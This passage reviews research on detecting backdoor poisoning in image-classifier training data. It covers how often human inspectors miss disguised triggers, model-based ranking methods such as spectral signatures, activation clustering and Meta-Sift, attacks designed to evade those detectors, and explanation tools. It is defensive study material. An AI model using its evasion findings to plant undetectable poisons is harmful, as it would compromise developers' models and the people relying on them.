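Blending, the early attempt at an invisible trigger, was one of the easiest triggers to see. In *Hide and Seek*, participants with reference images missed 82% of warped pictures. Nguyen and Tran's participants did much better, but they knew they were looking for warping and could compare some pictures with their originals. They noticed clues such as a round sign that was not quite round, or an edge that curved slightly. An auditor without such help probably has a miss rate closer to 82%.

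Half of the images in these two tests were poisons, so guessing would give a miss rate of about 50%. These miss rates are not directly comparable with Zeng and colleagues' 86%, which is close to what people would get by flagging about a tenth of the images at random.

Papers on new attacks often cite a score for how similar the poisoned image is to the original as evidence that the change is invisible. Liu and colleagues compared 24 such measures with what people noticed. When people saw both versions, the best measures had a correlation of about 0.8 with the detection rate. When people saw only the altered image, with no clean pictures for reference, the best correlation was 0.59. An auditor should therefore not treat a similarity score, high or low, as proof of whether a reviewer would catch the poison.

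### Changes that people see and accept

The realistic object in the last row of the table was a dog harness, which an image generator added to photographs. Participants had to tell these from photographs of dogs that really wore one. They could see the harness, but their answers were no better than guesses. An inspector looking for signs of tampering has no reason to object to a dog in a harness. With 5% of the training images poisoned, a real harness also set off the backdoor in 61% of 100 new photographs.

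Photo filters can also escape notice, because many people post filtered photographs and an auditor without the original has little reason to be suspicious. Participants in *Hide and Seek* flagged 98.6% of images altered with an Instagram filter when they saw the original alongside, but only 33% to 39% when they did not.

Reviewers also lose their best clue, a label that doesn't match its image, when a model trains without labels. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) describes an attack on such models that fooled people 49.5% of the time overall, compared with 4.9% for an older attack. Slight changes in colour still gave away some of the poisoned images.

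The most recent test also used larger pictures. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on developers who use an image generator to produce extra training pictures. The generator starts from a noisy version of a picture and removes the noise in steps. The attacker alters the generator's internal representation of the picture partway through, and the remaining steps smooth out the traces of this change. The researchers told twenty people what triggers usually look like, then showed them groups of five images and asked them to pick the poisoned one in each group.

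Participants chose wrongly 80.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, 80.4% on ImageNet photographs and 79.5% on photographs of cars, about the same as the 80% expected from guessing. They had an advantage over a real inspector because they knew that every group contained exactly one poison. The attack was less reliable on the larger pictures, succeeding 98.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, 72.4% on ImageNet and 39.9% on cars. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that Zeng and colleagues' labellers failed only because their images were small.

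### Where inspection earns its cost

The best reason to pay people to inspect a dataset is to find wrong labels. In Zeng and colleagues' test, reviewers caught about 92% of them. This work is useful even if nobody has attacked the data, because widely used datasets already contain labeling errors. Liu and colleagues cite an average error rate of 3.3% across ten of them.

People are also good at finding visible patches. Participants in *Hide and Seek* flagged about nine in ten, but very small patches in large pictures were harder to spot. Stripes are easy to see too, and *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) treats them as a weakness in an attack because an administrator might notice the unnatural pattern in the training data.

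Inspecting images by eye is less worthwhile when the clean images already look odd. On ImageNet, participants in *Hide and Seek* flagged fewer than 5.5% of clean images. On a set of handwritten digits with patches of photographs behind them, they flagged 30.3% with reference images and 48.8% without. An inspector of the second dataset would spend most of their time on false alarms. Noise is also easier to see against a plain background, such as a clear sky or a white wall, than in a busy scene.

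Looking at many images together may reveal patterns that seem harmless in a single image. A small square in the corner of one photograph could be a logo, but the same square in forty photographs with the same label is suspicious. The inspector can sort the images by label, view them as thumbnails, and enlarge any that share an odd detail. This should work for fixed patches and duplicated pictures, and perhaps for a blur or colour shift that affects a whole class. It is unlikely to help with patterns that differ from image to image. In the tests described here, people judged single images or small groups, so the results don't provide a miss rate for this kind of search.

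The choice of inspectors also matters. Liu and colleagues first tried to recruit participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95%. The answers were almost random. Workers called two images different about half the time, whether the images were identical or had nothing in common. Liu and colleagues noticed this only because they had included such pairs as a check. An auditor can run the same kind of check by adding some known poisons and some trusted images to the sample, which also gives those inspectors' miss and false alarm rates.

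Inspection is most efficient when a model first selects the images to review. Turner and colleagues found over 20 poisoned images among 300 selected this way. But their clean-label attack exploits this process, because when the model flags a strange airplane, the reviewer sees an airplane labeled "airplane" and returns the image to the dataset. For feature-only attacks, a reviewer's opinion that a flagged image looks fine is hardly evidence that it is clean, and should not be enough to clear it.

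## Ranking training examples with a model: the signals used and the assumption behind each

A model can rank the examples in a dataset by how suspicious they are, but someone first has to decide what counts as suspicious. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued that no rule can cover every attack because, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a backdoor trigger cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the images.

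### A trigger is also a feature

Their first example is a backdoor triggered by a hat. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A classifier trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. Yet a cat in a hat, labeled "cat", is a reasonable training example. The pasting was crude, but an image generator could make the hats look real, as with the dog harness that people could not tell from genuine ones.

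In the second example, the training data is unmodified. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make an ordinary classifier predict "tennis ball". Deer antlers work the same way on CIFAR-10. An attacker could use either object as a trigger, and an auditor would have no poisons to find.

Statisticians have methods for finding corrupted data. The guarantees of these methods depend on knowing roughly how clean data are distributed, for example along a bell curve, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs.

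The hat and tennis ball examples aren't a formal proof, but they are enough to rule out a detector that finds any trigger in any dataset. A detector that looks for triggers with a stated property can still work whenever the attack has that property. An auditor also has to ask separately whether somebody planted the hats and whether hats now change the model's answers. Tests on the model can help with the second question, but answering the first may depend on records of where the pictures came from.

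### Outliers in a network's activations

Many detectors assume that poisons and clean examples with the same label produce different activations. This is plausible for a backdoor with false labels, because a network may classify a bird as "bird" by its wings and beak, but an airplane as "bird" by the trigger added to it.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a ranking method:

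1. Train a network on the suspect dataset.
2. For each class, record the network's activations for every picture, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these activations vary most, called the top singular vector.
4. Score each picture by how far it lies from the average along that direction.
5. Remove the pictures with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

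The score for a picture x is

((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

where R(x) is the picture's activations, R̄ is the class average and v is the top singular vector. If most pictures in a class lie within 2 units of the average along v, and the poisons lie 9 units away, the clean pictures score up to 4 and the poisons score 81.

The method works only if the poisons are far enough from the clean pictures to influence v. Tran and colleagues proved that it separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisons' share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The distance the proof requires grows as poisons become rarer, from about 11σ when they make up 5% of the class to about 35σ at 0.5%. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the proof doesn't cover them.

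Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabeled pictures with small triggers to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000. One round of removal usually left no more than a handful of the poisoned pictures. In the worst case, 57 of 250 remained, but the attack's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to make the clean pictures more varied. It failed when applied to the raw pixels instead of the network's activations.

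The method removes pictures from a class whether or not it contains poisons. Tran and colleagues set the number removed per class at 1.5 times the maximum number of poisons they expected. If an auditor expects up to 250 poisons and treats all ten classes this way, the method removes 3,750 pictures, at least 3,500 of them clean. That is a false alarm rate of about 7%, even if the method finds every poison. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer also objected that the paper had not tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the algorithm.

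Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, used the same assumption but sorted the examples into groups. They took the activations from the last hidden layer, compressed them to ten numbers per example, and split each class into two clusters. The clustering algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so they proposed three ways to decide whether one of them is poisoned:

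- Compare the sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poisons usually split 85 to 15.
- Measure how well separated the clusters are, using a number called the silhouette score. Clean classes scored 0.07 to 0.11 and poisoned classes 0.09 to 0.33, so the ranges overlap slightly.
- Train a new network without one cluster and use it to classify that cluster. If the new network mostly gives the pictures a different label from the one in the dataset, they are probably poisons.

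Chen and colleagues found the last test the most reliable, though it requires more training. It also suggests which class the poisons came from, since a network trained without them will usually recognise a mislabeled stop sign as a stop sign.

On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned pictures from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.61% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs or film reviews. In the film reviews, the trigger was a made-up signature at the end of a positive review labeled negative.

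### When the activations overlap

These attacks all used false labels, which help to separate the activations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on the feature-only attack that hides its trigger until after training. The attacked class contained 100 poisons and about 800 clean pictures, and the defender knew which class it was. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 pictures the method flagged were poisons, although flagging 135 at random would have found about 15. The method found almost half of the poisons for only one pair.

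A subtle trigger can also make poisoned examples hard to separate from clean ones when the labels are false. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports this for a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Natural triggers are even harder to separate. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores for sets of clean pictures overlapped with those for sets that also contained natural triggers, and many of the clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers. This fits Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, since there is no reason to expect a network to represent a natural trigger differently from other features.

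Developers also use spectral signatures outside image classification. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on code. Every attack it tested succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

### Unusually low or high training loss

Another signal is how quickly a network learns an example. A trigger is often a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, so the loss may fall sooner on backdoored examples than on clean ones. In the version Zeng and colleagues tested, the auditor trains a network for five passes through the data and treats the examples with the lowest loss as the most suspicious. This took 210 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 5,411 seconds to train a network fully.

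Ranking by low loss assumes that poisons are easier to learn than clean pictures. Mislabeled pictures are usually harder to learn, because a cat labeled "truck" contradicts what the network learns from other cats. This ranking would then rate them the safest in the dataset. Turner and colleagues found their mislabeled poisons by looking for labels to which a classifier gave a low probability, which amounts to ranking by high loss.

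Whether a picture with a trigger has low or high loss also depends on the network's training data. The loss is low if the network was trained on similar poisons and high if it was trained only on clean pictures. An auditor therefore has to choose the training data and the type of attack to look for before interpreting the loss.

### Tracing an output back to the training data

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. If a model classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, attribution might identify the training pictures that caused the error. The most direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn, but this takes one training run per example.

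Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to deep learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. The influence of a training example z on the loss for a test example t is approximately

−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. The formula estimates how the loss on t would change if z were given slightly more weight in training. A negative value means the extra weight is estimated to lower the loss on t.

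An auditor looking for backdoors usually lacks a suitable t. Tran and colleagues point out that a backdoored model classifies ordinary test pictures correctly, so there is no error to trace. The auditor can use a misclassified picture as t after seeing an attack happen, but won't have one when checking data before deployment.

Self-influence avoids this problem by using the same training example for both z and t. It measures how much the model's loss on an example depends on having trained on it. A strange example should score high because the model learns little about it from the rest of the dataset. But if hundreds of poisons contain the same trigger, training on each one helps the model learn the others, so their scores may not stand out. The calculation is also slow, taking Zeng and colleagues about five and a half hours on top of training on CIFAR-10. They left it out of their ImageNet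 tests because it takes so much computation.

### The strongest feature in the dataset

Khaddaj and colleagues looked for groups of examples that support one another. They define a feature as anything that is either present in a picture or absent from it, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average output on pictures with the feature when exactly k of its training examples contain that feature. The output here is a measure of how strongly the model favours the picture's label. The strength of the feature is

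s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One signal is how much a model gains from one more training example with a given feature. A picture of a rare dog breed helps the model considerably with other pictures of that breed, while one more picture with grass in it makes little difference.

Khaddaj and colleagues base their detector on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset among those that occur equally often. They reason that, for a backdoor to work, the model should ignore the trigger when trained without poisons and respond strongly when trained with all of them, so adding poisons must have a large effect at some point. If another feature were stronger, it would make an even better trigger, and they see no reason to flag the weaker one first.

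To measure strength without knowing the features in advance, they used datamodels. A datamodel predicts a network's output on one picture by adding up a weight for every example in the training set. For each attack, Khaddaj and colleagues estimated the weights by training 100,000 small networks, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10. They could then score any group of pictures G:

average over pictures z in G of [ average weight of G's members for z − average weight of all other examples for z ]

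A high score means that the pictures in G help the network classify one another more than other pictures do. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin, and the datamodels are accurate enough, the highest-scoring group of the right size is exactly the set of poisoned pictures.

In practice, the auditor doesn't know the right group size, and finding the best group exactly is too slow. Even a simplified version of the problem took commercial software several days. Khaddaj and colleagues instead used an approximate method, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They started with random groups of various sizes and swapped pictures in and out as long as the score improved. They repeated this 1,000 times for each size, counted how often each picture ended up in a group, and usually removed the 10% that appeared most often.

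The method was tested on eight backdoors. The table shows four of them, with the accuracy of a retrained network on test pictures that contain the trigger. Low accuracy means the backdoor still works. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier method, assumes that training on poisons does not improve a model's accuracy on clean pictures.

| Attack and poison ratio | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Feature strength |
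|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% | 19.90% | 19.68% | 30.99% | 86.15% | 85.06% |
| False labels, 5% | 10.67% | 10.82% | 13.33% | 85.18% | 83.72% |
| Clean-label with perturbations, 5% | 41.89% | 51.05% | 85.60% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
| Clean-label without perturbations, 10% | 52.08% | 56.78% | 71.93% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

Activation clustering hardly helped, although it was nearly perfect in Chen and colleagues' tests. The difference may be partly because their datasets were simpler. Spectral signatures worked well on the perturbed clean-label attack and poorly on false labels, the reverse of what the earlier experiments would suggest. Knowing whether the labels are false is therefore not enough for an auditor to choose a method.

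Feature strength was the only method that worked in all eight cases, but inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six of them and did not require training 100,000 networks. Inverse self-paced learning was weaker when the clean-label poisons had no perturbation. It assumes that training on poisons does not help a model classify clean images, but an airplane image with a small trigger and the label "airplane" still helps a model recognize airplanes.

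The assumption behind feature strength can fail too. With one backdoor at a poison ratio of 5%, a random half of the dataset contained so many poisons that adding another made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%. They recognised the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned. An auditor would not know this and might need to try several subset sizes.

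Even a clean dataset has a strongest feature, so the flagged group could be pictures of tennis balls. If 1.5% of a dataset is poisoned, removing the top 10% gives a false alarm rate of at least 8.6%. The auditor still has to find out what the flagged pictures have in common and whether it matters.

### Splitting the dataset so that one part predicts the other badly

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues built for selecting clean images, assumes that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisons, because the poisoner has changed the pictures, the labels or both. The algorithm therefore searches for a training part B that leads to the highest loss on the rest of the data:

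maximise over B: the sum of L(θ(B), z) over all examples z outside B

where θ(B) are the parameters of a model trained on B. B must contain at least half of the data and the same number of examples from each class. This reflects a second assumption, that poisons are in the minority.

Trying every possible split would take too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in B. A small second network sets the weight from the example's loss. The algorithm alternates between training the classifier on the weighted examples and adjusting the second network so that low-weight examples have a higher loss. It repeats this from different random starting points, then randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs the pictures, averages each picture's weights, and keeps the pictures with the highest averages in each class.

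Zeng and colleagues compared Meta-Sift with five simpler methods. Each method selected the 1,000 pictures it ranked cleanest from a poisoned CIFAR-10, 100 from each class. Two of the simpler methods measure a picture's distance from a typical member of its class, which is either the average of the pictures or a picture reconstructed from the trained network. The table gives the number of poisons selected as a percentage of the number expected from random selection, so anything above 100% is worse than random.

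| Method | Random wrong labels | Cats labeled "dog" | Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor | Narcissus | Shafahi and colleagues' attack | Patch with false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class average | 96.5% | 48.0% | 20.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 111.0% |
| Distance from reconstructed picture | 134.8% | 40.0% | 83.3% | 1,000% | 273.3% | 114.0% |
| Spectral signatures | 20.0% | 104.0% | 166.7% | 60.0% | 130.0% | 72.0% |
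| Low early loss | 451.0% | 185.9% | 80.0% | 180.0% | 80.0% | 99.0% |
| Self-influence | 114.7% | 168.0% | 0% | 116.7% | 83.3% | 89.0% |
| Meta-Sift | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all twelve attacks, the five simpler methods did worse than random selection in 25 of 60 cases. The 1,000% figure means that all 100 pictures chosen from the attacked class were poisoned, although only 10% of that class was. Ranking by low early loss chose 4.5 times as many randomly mislabeled pictures as chance would, as expected, because it treats high loss as a sign of safety. Self-influence also did badly on wrong labels, even though developers commonly use influence functions to find them.

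The test was harder than ordinary detection in one respect, because the goal was a set with no poisons. A method that halves the number of poisons would fail this test but could still help choose pictures to review.

The detector that failed when one of its 100 reference images was a poison looks for unusual frequencies in an image, such as those produced by the sharp edges of a pasted patch. It did less badly in another test from the same paper, in which Zeng and colleagues gave it 100 reference images drawn at random from data with 5% poisons. It caught 44.88% of the patched images, compared with 89.27% when the reference set was clean and 88.54% when Meta-Sift chose the set.

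A few poisons also weakened other kinds of defence. One removes a backdoor by retraining the model on 1,000 trusted pictures. It reduced the attack's success rate to 12.58% when all the pictures were clean, but only to 81.82% when eight were poisons.

The pictures Meta-Sift selected as clean included no poisons for any of the attacks tested on CIFAR-10 or on three ten-class parts of ImageNet, and selection took about 500 seconds on CIFAR-10. Meta-Sift can reliably select only about 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good model. On a traffic-sign dataset, it could select about 4,000 clean pictures when the attack changed labels, but only about 2,000 with high precision under Narcissus, an attack that leaves labels correct. Meta-Sift leaves out most clean pictures too, so a picture it leaves out is not necessarily suspicious.

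### Guarantees and what they require

A detector can come with a proof if the auditor has data known to be clean. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) considers a dataset that was once clean and that someone may have altered since. The method trains one model on the clean data and another on the current version, then looks for inputs on which the two models disagree strongly.

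The Conformal Separability Test uses conformal prediction to compare the labels that two models find plausible for a picture. Each model assigns every label a p-value, the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the picture fits that label. Labels with a p-value above a chosen threshold ε form the model's set of plausible answers. The test flags the picture if the two sets have no label in common.

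Suppose ε is 0.05 and the picture shows a ship with a trigger. The clean model gives "ship" a p-value of 0.80 and "airplane" 0.02, while the poisoned model gives "ship" 0.01 and "airplane" 0.90. If all other labels have p-values below 0.05 in both models, the clean model accepts only "ship" and the poisoned model accepts only "airplane", so the test flags the picture.

Esfandiari and colleagues proved that such a disagreement has a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05, if the two datasets are independent and neither has been tampered with. The proof requires that the order of the examples carry no information, but it doesn't require a description of what clean pictures look like or a limit on the attacker's computing power.

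Much of the guarantee comes from how Esfandiari and colleagues define an effective attack. They call an attack on a picture effective if the clean model rejects the attacker's label and the poisoned model accepts only that label, so the two models have no accepted label in common. An attack that only makes the wrong answer more likely may fall outside this definition, and so outside the guarantee.

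In the main experiment, the attack placed small patches on random training pictures and changed their labels, choosing new pictures in each pass through the data. The test was then applied to 500 new pictures with the patch and 500 without. At a threshold of 0.05 and a poison ratio of 0.1%, it missed 2.4% of patched pictures on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.8% of clean ones. At a ratio of 0.01%, it missed 6.4% on CIFAR-10 and 27.5% on traffic signs. The attack still succeeded at that ratio, 97.57% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 87.77% on traffic signs.

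They also tried Witches' Brew, a feature-only attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen picture without altering that picture. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 runs. At a threshold of 0.15, the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false alarm rate of 3%.

These are error rates for inputs given to a finished model, not for training examples. The results suggest that the test can reveal whether a dataset has changed harmfully, but they don't give a miss rate for finding the poisoned examples. An auditor who receives a scraped dataset with no earlier clean version cannot use the test. Esfandiari and colleagues don't establish how much clean data the test needs.

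A developer can get another kind of guarantee by dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and taking a majority vote of their predictions. This requires neither a clean version nor a search for poisons. A poison affects only the model trained on its part, so a few poisons cannot overturn a large majority. However, accuracy falls because each model learns from less data. Khaddaj and colleagues add that many useful features occur in only a few examples, and that competitive accuracy is possible only when the guarantee covers a small number of poisons.

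### Attackers who know the method

An attacker who knows a detector's assumption can try to design poisons that violate it. In 2018, Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around activation clustering, since a poisoner has to keep poisoned and clean activations similar without controlling how the developer trains the network. Khaddaj and colleagues cite later attacks that succeeded against detectors of this kind. In Meta-Sift's own paper, two attempts to disguise poisons as clean pictures failed to get any into the 1,000 pictures it chose, though Zeng and colleagues leave open whether a better attack exists.

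But hiding has drawbacks for the attacker. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) studies what happens as an attacker adds more poisons. Its detector inspects a trained model rather than individual training examples. The paper measures how often the detector ranks a poisoned model as more suspicious than a clean one. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Pictures with a patch and false label | Attack success | Poisoned model ranked as more suspicious |
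|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 80% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 57% |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 96% |

Using fewer poisons also makes a backdoor easier to remove. Lukas and Kerschbaum repaired models by training them further on a small amount of trusted data. On CIFAR-10, using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set reduced the success rate of six existing attacks to 4% or less and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. They also designed an attack that spreads its trigger over several patterns, which survived the repair but was easy to detect. In their tests, only an attacker who controlled the training process, not just the data, could create a backdoor that both avoided detection and survived the repair.

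The trade-off protects a developer less if they only run a detector. With five poisons among the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, the attack worked more than two-thirds of the time and the detector did little better than chance. The attack's main weakness was that repairing the model would remove it, so the developer benefits from the trade-off only by repairing models that have passed the check.

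## Showing people explanations of the trained model: heat maps, concepts and reconstructed triggers

An auditor can train a model on the suspect dataset and study what it has learned, instead of judging training examples one by one. If a classifier relies on a small logo to label pictures "airplane", the training data probably linked the two, and the auditor can search the airplane pictures for that logo. Researchers have built many tools for explaining models to people, but these tools help an audit only if the person using them recognises that something is wrong.

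### How the tools work

A heat map colours each pixel of a picture by its importance to the model's answer. The simplest kind uses a gradient, as an attacker does. If F(x) is the model's score for a class, the importance of pixel i is

|∂F / ∂xᵢ|

which is how fast the score changes as the pixel gets brighter or darker. SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many copies of the picture, each with a little random noise added. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network. Integrated gradients start from a blank picture x̄, usually black, fade in the real one, and compute

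(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × average over α from 0 to 1 of ∂F/∂xᵢ, measured at x̄ + α(x − x̄)

With a black starting picture, the first factor is zero wherever the real picture is also black, so this method can never mark a black square as important. Occlusion, which needs no gradient, covers one part of the picture at a time and records how far the score falls.

A concept score measures how much a class depends on something a person has named. In TCAV, the person collects pictures of the concept, such as a hospital tag, and fits a linear classifier that separates their activations from those of other pictures. The classifier gives a direction v in activation space. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is ∇F · v, where the gradient is now taken with respect to the activations. A positive value means moving the activations towards "hospital tag" raises the score for the class.

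A third tool uses data attribution to list the training pictures that most influenced a model's answer. If the model was shown a picture with a tag and the listed pictures also have tags, the person may spot the pattern.

Feature synthesis makes new pictures that show what a network responds to. A computer starts from noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score for a class, with penalties that keep the result smooth enough to look at. Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, does this for a patch p that has to work on many pictures:

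minimise over p: average over pictures x of L(θ, x with p pasted in, target class) + penalty on p

The loss is low if the patch makes the model classify most pictures as the target class, and the penalty is lower for small or smooth patches. Neither kind of synthesis needs a picture that contains the trigger, but a heat map does because it can only mark what is already in the picture.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

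Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested heat maps, concept scores and influential examples on models with known flaws. They used X-rays of hands sorted into five age groups, X-rays of knees sorted by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They gave images in one class of each dataset a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. They were studying accidental shortcuts, but images altered this way would also make a feature-only poison.

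They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. They added the signal to pictures that a model had placed in other classes and counted how often its answer switched to the class linked to the signal. They called a model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

Three measures compare the explanations:

- **Known signal:** how closely the spurious model's explanation of a picture with the signal matches an ideal one that marks only the signal.
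- **Cause for concern:** how similar the two models' explanations are for pictures without the signal. If they are very similar, someone who doesn't know about the signal has nothing to notice.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' explanations are for pictures with the signal. If they are very similar, a person may conclude that the normal model relies on the signal too.

For heat maps, they used a standard visual similarity score and counted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

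| Heat map | Tag, known signal | Tag, cause for concern | Tag, false alarm | Blur, known signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The maps marked tags fairly well but barely marked the blur. They also marked tags that the model ignored. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal models' maps with the ideal map for a spurious model and found similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 for hands and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. So an auditor can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the model uses it.

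The cause-for-concern figures are harder to interpret. Three of the four are low, so the spurious model's maps differed from the normal model's even when the picture had no tag. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that heat maps would not reveal an unknown tag. This seems right for someone with one suspect model, who has no normal model's map to compare it with and would not know what a slight difference meant.

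Concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, with fewer false alarms than heat maps, but they did not reveal the blur. When the only concepts tested were the joints and bones a radiologist would examine, the scores for spurious and normal models looked alike. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that cuts pictures into segments and uses those as concepts, so that nobody has to come up with the concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

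For all three signals, including the blur, the lists of influential examples contained more training pictures with the signal when the test picture had it too. But the auditor has to choose such a test picture first. A common check on these lists is the share of top-ranked examples in the same class as the test picture. That share was higher for spurious models, so the check made them look better than normal ones.

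### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and didn't warn the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV concept scores, influential examples or only the model's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

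| Explanation shown | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

None of the tools led people to reject the spurious models unless they had been warned. The explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which may mean they raised some doubt, but influential examples lowered the rating of normal models by just as much. Among people who had been warned, only those shown concept scores rejected the spurious models, and Adebayo and colleagues limit this success to visible signals. Concept scores probably helped because they are named, so someone who suspects a tag can look up the score for "tag" if that concept was included.

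### A classifier reads the explanations instead

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied the same year in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). They trained a classifier to test whether explanations contain evidence of a flaw that people cannot see.

They worked with two sets of simple computer-generated shapes. For each signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 spurious models and 100 normal ones from different random starting points. They trained the classifier to tell spurious models from normal ones using explanations from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

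| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, flat shapes | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Influential examples, flat shapes | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Concepts, flat shapes | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| Heat maps, 3D shapes | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential examples, 3D shapes | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Concepts, 3D shapes | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Most surprisingly, heat maps revealed that a model had learned a shortcut even when the pictures did not contain the signal and belonged to classes unrelated to it. For 3D shapes, they did so at least 98% of the time, although Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps that a person could use. Learning a shortcut for one class seems to change how a network processes the others too.

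They also criticised the earlier measures. In a test with made-up explanations, heat maps of noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, and perfect ones scored 1. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity close to zero between two random pictures, so the score must depend heavily on the kind of picture and noise. The classifier's accuracy was easier to interpret, at 82.3% for the perfect heat maps and 51.2% for the noise.

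The reply changes the explanation of the failure more than it changes the advice to an auditor. Heat maps can contain the evidence, but the people reading them miss it. However, the classifier had been trained on dozens of models with the same signal, while the people did not know what the signal was. An auditor could plant signals in trusted data and train such a classifier, but it is unclear whether it would recognise signals that were not in its training data, or work on photographs.

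### Twelve planted triggers

The people in Adebayo and colleagues' study judged whether a model was reliable. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, set a more specific test, which was to identify a hidden trigger. They planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in an ImageNet classifier:

- Four had a patch as the trigger. A smiley emoji, for example, made the model answer "bullfrog".
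- Four had a style, such as giving the whole picture the texture of jaguar fur or wood grain.
- Four had an ordinary object that was already in the photograph. A fork made the model answer "cicada".

They chose triggers that the public would easily recognise. For each patch or style, they altered about one picture in 3,000. The patches worked at least 92% of the time and the styles at least 82%, but the objects worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

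Casper and colleagues first tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures that contained a patch trigger, an advantage an auditor would rarely have. They measured how well each map matched the patch's true position and compared the result with that of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The researchers add that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and groups of features.

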